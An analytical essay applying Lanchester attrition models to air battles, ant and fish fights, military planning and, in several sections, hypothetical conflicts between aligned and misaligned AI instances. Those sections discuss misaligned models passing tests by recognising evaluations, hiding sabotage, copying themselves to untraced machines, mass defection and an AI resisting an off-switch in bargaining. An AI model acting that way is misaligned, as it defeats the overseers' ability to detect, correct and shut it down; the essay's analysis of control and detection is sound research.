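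An earlier analysis, *Lanchester models and the battle of Britain* (Ian Johnson and MacKay, 2011), used daily data from 14 August to 30 October 1940. In the best fit, British losses grew with the number of German sorties to the power 1.2, and German losses grew with the same number to the power 0.9. British sorties did not appear in the fit. Doubling the number of German sorties therefore multiplied British losses by about 2.3 and German losses by about 1.9. Those powers imply exponents of 1.3 for the Luftwaffe and 1 for the RAF, so the two analyses agree on the German figure and differ somewhat on the British one.

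It is less clear that German numbers caused this pattern. The Luftwaffe chose when to attack in strength, so its daily sorties may partly measure how much fighting there was. Conditions also changed during the battle. After 15 September, losses fell sharply as a share of sorties, and the fit worsened.

Horwood and colleagues warn in an endnote that replacing actual German losses with the losses the RAF claimed at the time swaps the exponents, to 1.5 for the RAF and 0.8 for the Luftwaffe. British pilots overclaimed most on the days of heaviest fighting, and their claims grew almost with the square of the number of sorties they flew. An analyst in 1940 with only those claims would have found good evidence that large numbers favoured the RAF. Schaffer (1968), who extended Deitchman's work to small guerrilla engagements, thought that such equations could not predict how an insurgency would end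 but could help check whether casualty claims were believable.

The Pacific result is harder to interpret. Its data come from an undergraduate dissertation and fall into two periods, with 10 data points before a lull in mid-1943 and 46 after it. According to another endnote, Japan was on the defensive in the first period and the roles were "clearly reversed" in the second, but by then American forces were advancing across the Pacific. If the lower exponent belongs to whichever side is defending, the second period looks like a counterexample.

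The Korean figures matter because John Warden, the American officer who designed the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, relied on a 1970 study of Korea and twelve Second World War campaigns when he wrote that an outnumbered air force suffers even more than the ratio of numbers would suggest. Horwood and colleagues found no such effect in the Korean data. The data from the twelve campaigns do show some effect, but they give only one huge total for each campaign, and comparing these totals commits Helmbold's constant fallacy by treating a sortie in one campaign as equal to a sortie in another.

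The only large set of single engagements comes from Vietnam, where North Vietnamese fighters had 157 encounters with American F-105 fighter-bombers and 82 with F-4 fighters. Against F-4s, North Vietnamese losses rose with the number of aircraft on each side, and the two numbers together explained 23 per cent of the variation. Against F-105s, North Vietnamese losses rose slightly with the number of North Vietnamese aircraft, but not with the number of F-105s. On this evidence, the Americans should have sent F-4s in large groups to shoot down more aircraft, and the North Vietnamese should have flown in small groups. But most encounters involved only a few aircraft, and a test on such small numbers could easily miss an effect on American losses.

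Horwood and colleagues conclude that air combat is asymmetric and does not follow the square law. They make a good case against the square law, since its only support comes from their worst data. Their evidence for asymmetry is less convincing because it depends on modest differences between exponents, a Pacific campaign that changes direction halfway through, and a weak relationship in Vietnam.

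### The Big Wing dispute

British commanders argued over the same question during the Battle of Britain. Keith Park, whose 11 Group defended south-east England, sent up one or two squadrons at a time to reach German bombers early. Trafford Leigh-Mallory, whose 12 Group lay to the north, wanted to gather several squadrons in the air into "Big Wings" before they attacked (Fagan, Horwood and colleagues, *Bootstrapping the Battle of Britain*, 2020). At an Air Ministry meeting in October 1940, most of those present agreed that the RAF would destroy more German aircraft with a bigger advantage in numbers. Park and his superior, Hugh Dowding, lost their posts soon afterwards.

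Leigh-Mallory would have had a strong argument under the square law. Horwood and colleagues accept that more fighters shoot down more bombers. But they say that in a war of attrition the RAF needed to maximize German losses for each of its own, and that the ratio of losses hardly depended on the ratio of numbers. Big Wings also took time to climb and form up, so they often met the bombers after the bombs had fallen, which left airfields exposed. German fighters could also see a large formation coming. But late in the battle, the sight of so many British fighters did discourage German crews.

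Daily totals are only an indirect test of this, because they record how many aircraft flew on a day, not how many fought together. A day with many British sorties may have had no Big Wing. Park's case depends as much on timing as on any exponent, since he preferred one squadron above the enemy to three still climbing below it.

Fagan and colleagues analyzed the battle without an attrition law. They built thousands of alternative campaigns by drawing days at random from the historical record, with some days more likely to be drawn than others. Heavier attacks on airfields would have improved the Luftwaffe's chance of winning control of the air. Park's fighters were hard to find in the air, but they depended on airfields whose locations were fixed.

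Defenders in these wars often succeeded without destroying the attackers. In the Falklands in 1982, Argentina had about ten times as many aircraft as Britain had Sea Harriers, which usually patrolled in pairs. Argentine pilots who knew a patrol had detected them often dropped their bombs early and went home. The Harrier commander Nigel Ward argued in his memoir that two fighters among 10 or 15 attackers could easily keep track of each other, while the attackers would struggle to tell friend from foe. Ward had seen this in exercises, though he was also defending his own tactics against those of a rival squadron.

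Over North Vietnam, American fighters shot down 137 aircraft and lost 67 in air combat, but the North Vietnamese kept 60 to 75 interceptors in service for most of the war. Their fighters shot down only 42 of the 526 aircraft that the US Air Force and Navy lost in the bombing campaign of 1965–68, while guns on the ground shot down 430. The success of the defence is therefore poor evidence for any particular law of air combat.

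### Misaligned systems that pass as aligned

Data centres and public services are easy to find because customers have to be able to reach them. A misaligned instance that does its work well and passes its tests looks like the aligned instances around it. In Deitchman's terms, β would be the rate at which a misaligned instance could disable aligned ones, and α would depend on how well overseers could tell the two apart.

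Nobody has a reliable way to identify misaligned models. Developers test models before release and monitor them afterwards, but AISI reported in December 2026 that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor. Recent models often recognise that they may be in a test, and in one of AISI's tests a new model considered this possibility in nearly every case. An aligned model could recognise a test just as well, so this is not a sign of misalignment. But it makes a good result less informative, because a misaligned model that suspected a test would have a strong reason to behave well. If such a model also suspected a test during real work, it would have a reason to behave well there too, which might delay an attack without making the model easier to identify.

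False alarms are a second difficulty. Suppose a test flags 90 per cent of misaligned instances and 5 per cent of aligned ones. If 400 of 1,000 instances are misaligned, the test flags 360 of them and 30 aligned instances, and the aligned side could reasonably shut down all of them. If only 10 are misaligned, the test flags 9 of them and about 50 aligned instances. Much like the peacekeepers in Gaver and Jacobs's model, the aligned side would then have to investigate each case or shut down more than five aligned instances for every misaligned one.

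Deitchman's model also assumes that hidden units stay hidden while they attack. Sabotage by an AI system would probably leave traces, such as logs or damaged files, so attacking faster would raise α along with β. The number of aligned instances needed to win rises with the ratio of β to α, so attacking less often helps the hidden side only if it reduces α by a larger proportion than β. If the misaligned instances in the running example attacked half as often and this cut α by 75%, the aligned side would need 1,265 instances instead of 894. If it cut α by only 25%, the aligned side would need 730.

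The biggest difference from guerrillas is that copies of a model share the same parameters. Soldiers who catch one guerrilla still have to find the rest. If the misalignment lies in the parameters, overseers who catch one copy have good reason to suspect every other copy, and the developer usually knows where those are running. If the misalignment comes from something particular to one instance, such as instructions that an outsider slipped into its work, catching that instance gives overseers little information about the others, and Deitchman's model fits better.

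With shared misalignment, the fight would have two stages. At first, the 400 misaligned instances remove 40 aligned ones per interval and lose none of their own. Then the aligned side identifies the model responsible, and both sides use aimed fire with an effectiveness of 0.1. If identification takes two intervals, the aligned side still has 520 instances and wins with about 332 left. If it takes six, the aligned side is down to 360 and loses. The aligned side's lead is gone after five intervals, so better detection would help mainly by being faster.

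### When the advantage reverses

Once overseers have identified a misaligned system on hardware they control, it is an easy target. It cannot move the data centre it runs in, and the operator can cut the power, disconnect the network or withdraw the system's access to other machines. MacKay warns that dispersed units lose their protection once the enemy can aim, and the same applies here.

The roles in Deitchman's equations may also swap. Suppose the aligned side can aim, while the misaligned side has to search for the systems that are shutting it down. The aligned side then wins if αA is greater than βB²/2. With α at 0.1, β at 0.0001, and 600 aligned instances against 400 misaligned ones, αA is 60 and βB²/2 is 8. The aligned side wins and loses 80 instances, so it could have won by starting with just over 80. The same two forces, with their effectiveness values exchanged, produce the opposite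 result because a different side is hidden.

This reversal requires more than detection. Even if overseers know a system's intentions, it is still hidden if it has already copied itself to machines nobody has traced. An operator may also hesitate to act if the same servers run a hospital's records. Kaplan and colleagues found that when a government wants to avoid civilian casualties, insurgents gain by mixing with civilians even if the government knows which stronghold they are in, because it may then decide not to attack. If a developer rents its hardware, the cloud company may have to act, perhaps on evidence it has not seen before.

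The aligned side can prepare some protection of its own. Dowding and Park committed only part of their force at a time and rotated squadrons through the battle, and German fighters could not reach the airfields north of the Thames. For AI, the equivalent would be to keep monitoring systems and shutdown controls on separate hardware that the monitored models cannot reach.

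## Tests on ants, chimpanzees and other animals

Human battles are a poor test of the attrition laws partly because commanders decide how many men to send and where. Ants have no commanders, and an experimenter can put 40 fighters from one colony and 10 from another in a dish, leave the floor open or fill it with obstacles, count the dead, and repeat the battle with new fighters from the same colonies.

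The biologists Nigel Franks and Lucas Partridge proposed in 1993 that Lanchester's laws might explain how ants fight. The square law should hold on open ground, where several ants can attack one, and numbers should matter most. The linear law should hold in tunnels and other tight places, where ants have to fight one on one, and individual strength should count for as much as numbers. Franks and Partridge used the square law to explain why army ants rely on huge numbers of workers that are smaller than their prey.

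Other biologists found patterns that seemed to fit the laws. Whitehouse and Jaffe, in *Ant wars*, reported that leaf-cutting ants sent many large soldiers against a simulated vertebrate attacker but relied on small workers against rival ants. Invasive ants also tend to be smaller than their non-invasive relatives. But Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons (2003), in *Lanchester's attrition models and fights among social animals*, point out that many things besides war affect an ant's size, and that in some species the larger workers do most of the fighting. They knew of no animal study that had checked whether the laws predicted deaths.

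### Counting dead ants and termites

Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons expected numbers to matter less among animals than under the square law, because animals fight in contact. Strong jaws help an animal survive as well as kill, whereas a rifle doesn't stop bullets. Under the square law, a side outnumbered 3 to 2 ordinarily needs fighters 2.25 times as good to draw. If fighting ability protects an animal as much as it harms the enemy, the side needs fighters only 1.5 times as good under the same law.

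Crowding also reduces the value of numbers, since the tenth ant to attack an enemy adds less than the second. In one version of their equations, an animal that faces r enemies on average has a risk of death proportional to the enemy's effectiveness times

r / (r + 3)

This value cannot exceed 1, however large r becomes, and it is 0.5 when r is 3. By this formula, a side outnumbered 3 to 2 would have to be 1.8 times as effective as its enemy to draw, compared with 2.25 times under the square law. A side outnumbered 9 to 1 would have to be 21 times as effective, compared with 81 times under the square law. Crowding therefore reduces the advantage of a large lead much more than that of a small one.

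To measure the size exponent, n, Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons proposed taking workers of one size from two colonies and making them fight at several force ratios. The right exponent is the one for which

(A₀^n − A^n) / (B₀^n − B^n)

comes out about the same in every battle. With n equal to 2, this is the ratio that Helmbold calculated for human battles. But the same two colonies supply all the fighters here, so there is much better reason to treat their effectiveness as constant.

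Adams and Plowes published a test on fire ants in 2005, in which deaths did not follow the square law. *Applying Lanchester's laws to the interspecific competition of coral reef fish* (Černý, Lee and colleagues, 2018) reports that the best exponent was neither 1 nor 2, and that an ant's readiness to attack seemed to be the main influence on how well it fought. Batchelor, Santini and Briffa (2012) concluded in *Size distribution and battles in wood ants* that a group's fighting ability was the sum of its members' abilities, which is closer to the linear law.

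When Elizabeth Clifton reviewed the animal studies in 2020, biologists had used the laws to interpret ants' body sizes and how army ant colonies split, but had done little to test them. *An Experimental Test of Lanchester's Models of Combat in the Neotropical Termite* (Clifton, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) describes 27 staged battles between colonies from a Costa Rican rainforest. Each battle had 50 workers in a small dish, split 40 to 10, 25 to 25 or 10 to 40, with their abdomens painted to show their colony. The experimenters left out soldiers, which shoot a sticky substance that works better on ants than on other termites. In dishes without enemies, no more than two termites died in 12 hours, so fighting probably caused nearly all the deaths in the battles.

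If termites from both colonies are equally effective, a group of 40 that fights a group of 10 until one side is wiped out should lose about one termite under the square law and ten under the linear law. The larger side's observed advantage was smaller than the square law predicts.

The advantage also had a different cause from the one Lanchester described. In his equations, a fighter does the same damage however many companions it has, but video of the battles showed that termites killed more effectively when nestmates were present. Scientific American's *Battles among Ants Resemble Human Warfare* describes such teamwork in a Malaysian rainforest, where three small ants held an enemy still until a larger one came and cut it apart.

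Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons had suggested distinguishing teamwork from the square law by comparing fights that stop at the first death with fights that continue. Under the square law, the larger side's exchange ratio improves as its lead grows. In the running example, the aligned side loses 0.67 instances for each misaligned instance lost at the start, but 0.38 over the whole fight. If short and long fights have the same ratio, the square law is probably not the explanation, even if the larger side does very well.

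### When chimpanzees join a fight

The best-known study of mammals, *Chimpanzees and the mathematics of battle* (Wilson, Britton and Franks, 2002), used the square law to predict when chimpanzees would be willing to enter a contest, rather than how many would die. Its data came from playback experiments, in which researchers play recorded calls to animals and watch how they respond. The model predicted that a group would join in only if it outnumbered its rivals by at least 1.5 to 1.

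The chimpanzees' behaviour depended on the size of their group. But Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons note that Wilson and colleagues did not compare the square law to models with a lower exponent, so the results do not specifically support the square law.

The threshold could fit either law. At 1.5 to 1, each member of the larger side has about a 1 in 4 chance of dying in a fight to the finish under the square law. Animals willing to accept that same risk under the linear law would wait until they outnumbered their rivals by about 4 to 1. An observer who knows only when the animals join in therefore can't tell which law applies without also knowing how much risk they accept.

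### Meat ants, Argentine ants and a computer game

Lymbery, Webber and Didham (2023), in *Complex battlefields favor strong soldiers over large armies in social animal warfare*, tested the effect of terrain directly. They first set a few strong knights against growing numbers of weaker swordsmen in the computer game Age of Empires II. According to *Ant warfare* (2023), their summary for general readers, the knights could beat up to 50 swordsmen on open ground. On a map where barriers of water funnelled the attackers, nine knights could beat up to 70.

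Those figures allow a rough estimate of how much the water changed the fight. If nine knights also fought on the open map and the square law held there exactly, a knight was about 31 times as effective as a swordsman. A size exponent of about 1.7 would then account for the result on the map with water. Under the linear law, the nine knights could have beaten more than 270 swordsmen, so the water moved the fight only part of the way from the square law to the linear one.

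For the live battles, Lymbery and colleagues put 20 Australian meat ants in a plastic container with between 5 and 200 Argentine ants, an invasive species. Some containers had bare floors, and others had narrow wooden strips glued down. A meat ant is nearly four times as long as an Argentine ant and nearly 40 times as heavy, according to ZME Science. The meat ants killed all their opponents in every battle. More meat ants died as the number of Argentine ants grew, but fewer died in the containers with strips than in the bare ones.

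The paper claims that open ground favours numbers and complex ground favours strong fighters, which is more modest than the common summary that it confirmed the square law. The list of winners could not have confirmed that law. To beat 200 Argentine ants, 20 meat ants must each be more than 10 times as effective as an opponent under the linear law, and more than 100 times under the square law. If effectiveness rises in proportion to weight, a meat ant is 40 times as effective, and only the linear law fits. But if its weight also makes it 40 times as hard to kill, the advantage is 1,600-fold and both laws fit. Duels might have helped to settle this, but a lone meat ant and a lone Argentine ant often refused to fight.

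The meat ants' deaths are good evidence for the more modest claim. Fewer meat ants died in the containers with strips, even though all the Argentine ants died in both kinds of container, so the strips did more than slow the fighting. The ground was the only planned difference between the containers.

### How many can attack at once

Terrain matters because it affects how many fighters can reach one enemy at once, but animals can fight one-on-one even where a larger side would have room to surround its enemies. *Neuromodulation of Nestmate Recognition Decisions by Pavement Ants* describes experiments in open dishes where workers that began fighting did so in pairs for many hours. The ants rarely fought when one ant met another, but commonly did when two groups of ten met.

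Tunnels don't always have the expected effect either. In *Testing the predictions of Lanchester's laws of combat*, fire ant colonies of equal total weight but different worker sizes fought in open arenas and in tubes. Colonies with many small workers should have suffered most from the loss of open ground, but the type of arena made no significant difference to how many died.

Černý and colleagues studied reef fish, which compete at close quarters. They watched 23 species off the island of Mo'orea in French Polynesia and recorded which fish drove others away. In 83 encounters, the two sides had different numbers. With body mass as the measure of effectiveness, the four methods they compared had these results:

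| Method of predicting the winner | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Numbers alone | 23 per cent |
| Square law | 49 per cent |
| Linear law | 66 per cent |
| Body mass alone | 70 per cent |

The linear law did better than the square law, but the test of both was weak. In every encounter but one, a single fish faced several of another species, so the data provide little evidence about larger groups. Body mass was also a doubtful measure of effectiveness, since it did not significantly predict which species dominated in one-on-one encounters. Body mass correctly predicted 11 encounters that the linear law did not, and 8 of them involved the dusky farmerfish, an aggressive species that defends its territory. With that species excluded, the linear law had the best record.

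Černý and colleagues also found a flaw in an earlier ant study, which had tested the linear law with one-on-one contests. When each side has one fighter, squaring the numbers changes nothing, so the linear and square laws both predict that the better fighter will win.

Larger groups of animals usually win, according to a review of earlier research in *Coordination costs may counteract the positive effects of a larger group size*. Both the linear and square laws predict this when fighters are equally good, so it doesn't favour the square law over the linear one. Vervet monkeys are an exception. Their larger groups are more spread out, and spread-out groups are less likely to win, perhaps because members have trouble acting together. *Fighting force and experience combine to determine contest success* (Green, Thompson and Cant, 2022) used 19 years of records on banded mongooses and found that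 the number of males and the age of the oldest male were the strongest influences on victory. An old male may help because he has been in more fights.

### Narrow ground for software

The meat ants faced the same enemies in both kinds of container and lost fewer ants in the kind with obstacles on the floor. So the size exponent depends on the conditions of the fight and is not fixed for a given pair of fighters. For AI systems, the exponent would depend on how many instances could attack one target at once, so a conflict between the same two models could follow different Lanchester laws on different networks.

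Suppose 150 aligned instances, each four times as effective as a misaligned one, face 400 misaligned instances. Under the square law, the misaligned side wipes out the aligned side and has 265 instances left. If the two sides have to fight in duels, the aligned side wins with 50 left. A network divided into segments with few connections between them might force them into duels, as the wooden strips did for the meat ants.

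Such barriers help whichever side has fewer but stronger units, which could be the misaligned side. They are a poor choice for a side that relies on numbers, because it would lose far more units in duels than in the open.

The comparison with animals has limits. Ants have to touch an enemy to hurt it, and only so many fit around one body, whereas thousands of programs can send requests to the same server. The capacity of the connection or the number of separate flaws would limit how many could attack at once. An ant uses its jaws for both attack and defence, but an AI system that is good at breaking into other machines may run on a badly defended one. Its skill would then help it less in a fight than a meat ant's strength does.

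Ants also die one at a time, while one flaw might disable many copies of a model. Ants cannot move strips of wood glued to the floor, but an attacker that takes over the machines separating two parts of a network can let the rest of its force through.

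## What attrition equations leave out of war

Unlike ants in a dish, armies follow orders and can retreat. They also surprise each other and make peace. Lanchester's equations have no terms for retreat, surprise or peace. In the 1980s, while Western analysts argued over whether NATO could stop a Soviet attack, several critics asked whether the equations described war at all.

John Lepingwell's 1987 review, *The Laws of Combat? Lanchester Reexamined*, described the shortcomings of Lanchester's laws. One is that Lanchester's A and B are numbers of men or ships, but analysts often used a score that combined the number and quality of an army's weapons. In *Aggregation, Disaggregation, and the 3:1 Rule in Ground Combat*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Davis (1995) cites Lepingwell when he warns that such scores easily lead to contradictions. He finds it cleaner to count units and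 put their quality into the effectiveness rates. Using a share of compute to measure an AI force has the same weakness, because the share doesn't fix the number of instances.

### Armies that leave before they are destroyed

In Lanchester's equations, both sides fight until one is destroyed, however fast it is losing forces. Epstein (1985), in *The Calculus of Conventional War*, argued that the equations miss the basic dynamics of war, and proposed a model in which each side has a limit on the share of its force it will accept losing in a day. A defender whose losses exceed its limit withdraws, which gives up ground but slows the losses on both sides. An attacker whose losses are below its limit presses harder.

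In *Stochastic processes in a discrete model of ground combat* (2019), McLennan-Smith, Nelson and colleagues run a version of this model that starts with 350,000 attackers and 200,000 defenders, and in which three attackers are lost for every two defenders. On the first day the attackers lose 52,500, or 15 per cent of their force, and the defenders lose 35,000, or 17.5 per cent. The defenders' losses exceed their limit of 15 per cent, so they begin to fall back, at first by about 600 metres a day.

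Retreat does not change the winner in this example. The exchange ratio is constant, as it is under the linear law, so the attackers lose 300,000 in destroying 200,000 defenders and have 50,000 left. *Epstein's Adaptive Model of War*, a set of lecture notes, explains that Epstein lets the analyst choose the exchange ratio and make it depend on the size of each force. His objection to Lanchester is good, but the analyst has to decide how much numbers matter before running his model.

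Early withdrawal also makes the laws harder to test. Moffat (2006) shows in *Mathematical Modelling of Information Age Conflict* that while losses are small, the square law gives almost the same results as a linear law with suitable effectiveness values. A fight that one side breaks off early is therefore poor evidence for either law. An AI system could withdraw only if it had other machines to run on. If nobody could trace those machines, Deitchman's guerrilla equations would fit better.

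### Small fights and luck

In *A proposed foundation for a theory of combat*, Ancker (1995) judged the theory of combat "seriously deficient" and proposed rebuilding it on two axioms: combat is a network of small firefights, and each firefight is a random process.

Gafarian and Manion, in *Some Two-on-Two Homogeneous Stochastic Combats*, object to applying the square law to 1,000 soldiers against 1,000. The law assumes they all fight in a single battle, and it gives the same result every time, though no real fight would go the same way twice.

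Suppose three aligned instances fight two equally effective misaligned ones, and each side's chance of suffering the next loss is proportional to the number of its enemies. Three times in five, the misaligned side loses the first instance, and its last one then has a 1 in 24 chance of beating all three opponents. Two times in five, the aligned side loses the first instance, which leaves an even fight of two against two. The misaligned side's chance of winning is therefore 3/5 × 1/24 + 2/5 × 1/2, or 22.5 per cent. The same calculation for larger forces gives these results:

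| Forces | Chance that the smaller side wins |
|---|---|
| 3 against 2 | 22.5 per cent |
| 6 against 4 | 14 per cent |
| 30 against 20 | 0.7 per cent |
| 600 against 400 | practically zero |

Luck matters less in larger battles because good and bad luck tend to cancel out over many losses. With four times as many units on each side, the random swings are about half as large relative to the size of the forces.

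An even fight never ends in Lanchester's equations, but when hits are random, luck decides the winner, however large the two sides are. When two units fight two, the winner still has both its units two times out of three. According to the Dupuy Institute, Brian McCue's book *Beyond Lanchester* makes the general point that the outcome the square law predicts is one of the least likely.

Even this random version is too simple for very small fights. It assumes that a marksman who has been aiming for a minute is no more likely to hit in the next second than one who has just begun. Gafarian and Manion tried a different pattern of times between shots and found that both the square law and its usual random version were very poor approximations for fights of two against two.

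Luck also cancels out only if the losses are independent. McLennan-Smith and colleagues let the exchange ratio vary at random from day to day, so that a bad day affected all the attackers at once. The attackers always won without this variation but sometimes lost with it, despite their large numbers. Copies of one AI model face this kind of shared luck too, because they may all have the same flaw.

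### How forces are used

Stephen Biddle's *Military Power* (2004) argues that how armies use their forces matters more than how many they have. Armies that use cover, disperse and combine different weapons can survive fire that would destroy a larger force caught in the open. An attrition equation can include these tactics only as a change in effectiveness, which its user has to know before the fight.

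Some effects of combat involve no losses. In *Lanchester's Square Law in Theory and Practice*, Johnson (1989) compared the law with mock battles at the US Army's National Training Center and concluded that the law omits suppression, the tendency of soldiers under fire to take cover and stop shooting. An AI instance that stops work to check whether someone has tampered with it is also out of action for a time, and a false alarm that takes little effort to raise might be enough to cause this.

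The 1991 war with Iraq shows how much such factors can matter. According to the Dupuy Institute, Defense Department war games reportedly predicted tens of thousands of American casualties, which was too high by several orders of magnitude. But the institute also notes that Biddle himself called the record of predictions based on how forces are employed "poor".

Trevor Dupuy, the American military historian who founded the Dupuy Institute, thought the problem was that theories were built from the bottom up. He argued that duels are only a small part of war, and the institute quotes his view that analysts can learn how duels fit together only from records of real combat. His successors complain that hardly anyone checks models this way. In 1997 they listed five combat models that had been tested against real events, and a 2005 review found only one more test, which was their own.

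Three army analysts replied in 2018 that the simulations they used met strict Defense Department standards for validation. The institute asked to see the validation reports. It has a rival model and keeps its best data private for business reasons, so it is not a neutral critic, but publishing the reports would be an easy way to answer its criticism.

### Why armies still use the equations

One reason people use equations that leave out chance is convenience. Taylor and Brown, of the US Naval Postgraduate School, say that planners use them for computational reasons, even though combat is a complex random process. Gafarian and Manion's exact solution for two marksmen against two took two to three hours to compute on a mainframe. Lanchester's equations are easy to solve, their assumptions are easy to see, and people can use them to show why concentrating forces matters.

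In *Combat Modeling Issues*, Davis, Blumenthal and Gaver respond to the critics by calling the original equations "largely irrelevant" to the Defense Department's work, which relies on large simulations. A simulation may use an attrition equation for a short period in one area, then change the effectiveness values to allow for terrain, defences and new orders before the next period. Two of RAND's simulations used equations that analysts had loosely fitted to historical data. Written in Bracken's form, these equations would have a size exponent of about 1.6, which makes a 60:40 lead in numbers equivalent to a 1.9-fold advantage in effectiveness.

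Davis and colleagues also reject the argument that the equations must fail because their assumptions are unrealistic. School textbooks derive the ideal gas law by imagining billiard balls flying between walls, but the law doesn't depend on gases being like that. An attrition law could likewise hold for a whole battle even if no soldier behaved as the derivation assumes. But physicists have measured gases many times, while Davis and colleagues admit that nobody knows when such equations are valid for combat.

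### When a local square law stops holding

Davis's RAND study supposes that the square law is exactly right in each sector of a front, and works out what happens when the sectors are added together. The answer depends on what the commanders do:

- If both sides spread their forces evenly and keep constant reserves, the whole front also follows a square law.
- If the attacker concentrates on a few sectors and nobody moves afterwards, the front still follows a square law, but the effectiveness values depend on the attacker's plan and how well the defender anticipated it.
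- If both sides bring up reserves or move troops between sectors during the battle, there is usually no exact law with constant effectiveness.

Davis illustrates this with the 3:1 rule, an old rule of thumb that an attacker needs three times the defender's numbers against prepared positions. Under the square law, the rule implies that each defender is nine times as effective as an attacker. Suppose 1,000 defenders hold ten sectors, with 100 in each. The attacker would need 3,000 to break even everywhere. But an attacker with only 1,600 could send 520 to each of two sectors and use 70 in each of the others to keep the defenders there busy. The attacker would win both main fights, with about 425 left in each.

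After allowing for reserves, Davis estimates that the break-even ratio of attacker to defender across a whole front is about 1.6 to 1, with a range from 1.2 to 2.1. In mobile warfare, where the defender has no special advantage, the ratio falls to about 0.8 to 1, so an outnumbered attacker could win.

This works only if the main fights end before the defender can send help. If the defender can move forces much faster than local fights are decided, the 3:1 rule holds for the larger area too. An aligned side could start extra instances at a threatened data centre far faster than an army could move a division, but a software attack might be faster still.

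### One strike or one defection

Some conflicts between AI systems would end without the gradual losses that attrition laws describe. Davis and colleagues note that armies sometimes win without a long battle because the enemy's command collapses. If 400 misaligned instances depended on one set of credentials, revoking those credentials might stop all 400. Such a strike differs from the missile salvos that naval analysts model because it disables every unit through something they share.

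Running several separately developed models does not always protect the aligned side better than running one. Suppose the misaligned side has a 10 per cent chance of finding a flaw that disables all copies of any given model. If the 600 aligned instances are copies of one model, they have a 10 per cent chance of being wiped out. If they are 200 copies each of three models with unrelated flaws, there is a 24 per cent chance that exactly one model fails, leaving 400 aligned instances against 400 misaligned ones. If the aligned side wins half of those fights and loses whenever two or more models fail, its chance of losing the war is about 15 per cent.

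With 900 aligned instances against 100, the same precaution works very well, because any one of the three models could win alone. The aligned side loses only if all three fail, which has a 0.1 per cent chance. Diversity helps a side that would still be ahead after losing one model.

A side is hurt more when its instances defect than when they are destroyed. If 200 of the 600 aligned instances are destroyed, each side has 400. If those 200 change sides instead, 400 aligned instances face 600 misaligned ones, and the misaligned side now has the 9 to 4 lead in strength under the square law. Human soldiers usually desert for their own reasons and at different times, but copies with the same parameters, given the same information, may all make the same decision at once. A mass switch could also favour the aligned side, if a developer replaced a misaligned model on every machine it controlled.

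Copies of one AI model may also avoid a coordination problem that weakens human crowds. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that one man with six bullets can hold off a mob of twenty if its members cannot coordinate. An attrition law would count twenty against one, but nobody wants to be among the first six. Copies of one model might not care which of them survived, and could predict each other's choices well. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, suggests building AI systems with very different architectures to make it harder for them to act together against people. This variety might also make it harder for aligned systems to cooperate in a defence.

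### A bargain instead of a fight

Most conflicts do not end in war, because war destroys some of what the sides are fighting over. Goldstein uses a standard model from political science to ask when AI systems and humans would fight anyway. If side A has probability p of winning and war destroys a fraction d of the resources at stake, war is worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. Those values add up to 1 − d, so some division of the undamaged resources is always better for both sides than war.

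Attrition laws can suggest how large d would be. In the running example under the square law, the aligned side is almost certain to win, but only 447 of the 1,000 instances survive. If the other instances' hardware is also destroyed, the aligned side ends up with less than the 600 it started with, so both sides would have more in peace. War would look better to the aligned side if it could capture the enemy's machines intact, or if it feared what the misaligned side would later do with them.

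Goldstein expects bargaining to fail for two main reasons. The first is poor information about strength. Test scores for AI systems do not translate into chances of victory, there are no past wars between AIs and humans to learn from, and both sides have a reason to bluff. If d is 0.2 and each side thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, each values war at 0.56, and no division can give both of them that much.

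Uncertainty about which attrition law applies could cause the same disagreement. Suppose 100 misaligned instances, each 20 times as effective as an aligned one, face 900 aligned instances. The misaligned side wins under the linear law and loses under the square law. If each side believed the law that favoured it, both would expect victory, even if they agreed on the size and effectiveness of each force.

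Goldstein's other reason is that the sides may be unable to commit to a deal. Suppose the aligned side has a 70 per cent chance of winning today but will have only 30 per cent next year, with d again at 0.2. War today is worth 0.56 to it. Next year the misaligned side could get 0.56 by fighting, so it would have no reason to leave the aligned side more than 0.44. It could promise more now, but the aligned side would have no reason to believe it. Some deals would themselves cause such a shift. For example, an AI system that agreed to an off-switch would lose much of its power to enforce the rest of the bargain.

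Human enemies also limit their wars by recognising obvious boundaries, such as coastlines or the line between soldiers and civilians. Goldstein worries that AIs and humans would share few of these boundaries, because AI systems may have no civilians or cities. Two groups of AI systems would be more alike and could agree, for example, to spare the data centres they both depend on. But their relative power could still change quickly, so the commitment problem would remain.

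More optimistic participants in the debate over AI takeover argue that, as long as no system holds most of the power, AI systems with different goals will usually find they do better through trade and law than through war. A capable system could grow rich by selling its work. It would also want secure property rights, because newer and stronger systems might otherwise take what it owned.

Their opponents reply that misaligned systems might obey the law only until they could break it safely, or might join forces and divide everything among themselves. Goldstein also sees trade as a way to make peace more attractive, so the disagreement is mostly about whether agreements would survive a change in power. The case for peace is much stronger at 60:40 than at 90:10. Under the square law, 900 instances would lose only about 6 while destroying 100, so they would have little reason to bargain if they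 wanted those 100 gone.

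## Replaced losses: reinforcement, production and AI instances that can be copied again

The square law assumes that neither side replaces its losses, but countries at war keep recruiting soldiers and building weapons. An AI developer can replace some losses without building anything, by restarting a stopped copy on the same machine.

### Adding production to the square law

Suppose that A gains p new units a day and B gains q. (In Bracken's equations these letters were powers, but here they are rates of production.) The square law becomes

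dA/dt = p − βB

dB/dt = q − αA

MacKay points out that equations with reinforcement terms are still easy enough for a first-year undergraduate to solve. If both sides have the same effectiveness, k, production exactly covers losses on both sides when A is q/k and B is p/k. Subtracting these two numbers from A and B leaves the ordinary square-law equations, and the side with the larger remainder wins. So A wins if

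A₀ + p/k > B₀ + q/k

In *Theoretical analysis of the general linear model for lanchester-type combat*, Taylor (1982) makes a similar simplification to a more general model with replacements, and shows that the simpler form also describes battles that end when a force falls to a fixed size.

Producing one more unit a day helps a side as much as starting the war with 1/k more units. Suppose k is 0.1 a day, A starts with 600 units and gains 10 a day, and B starts with 400 and gains 40 a day. A's production counts as 100 extra starting units, for a total of 700, and B's counts as 400, for a total of 800, so B wins. Without production, A would have won in eight days with 447 units left.

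This result would be hard to predict from the early fighting. After eight days, A is down to 400 units and B to 324. The two sides are equal on day 11, with 333 each, and A loses its last unit on day 22, when B has 558.

Production matters more when the fighting is slow. If k were 0.2, A's total would be 650 and B's 600, so A would win before B's factories could make up the difference. In this example A wins whenever k is above 0.15.

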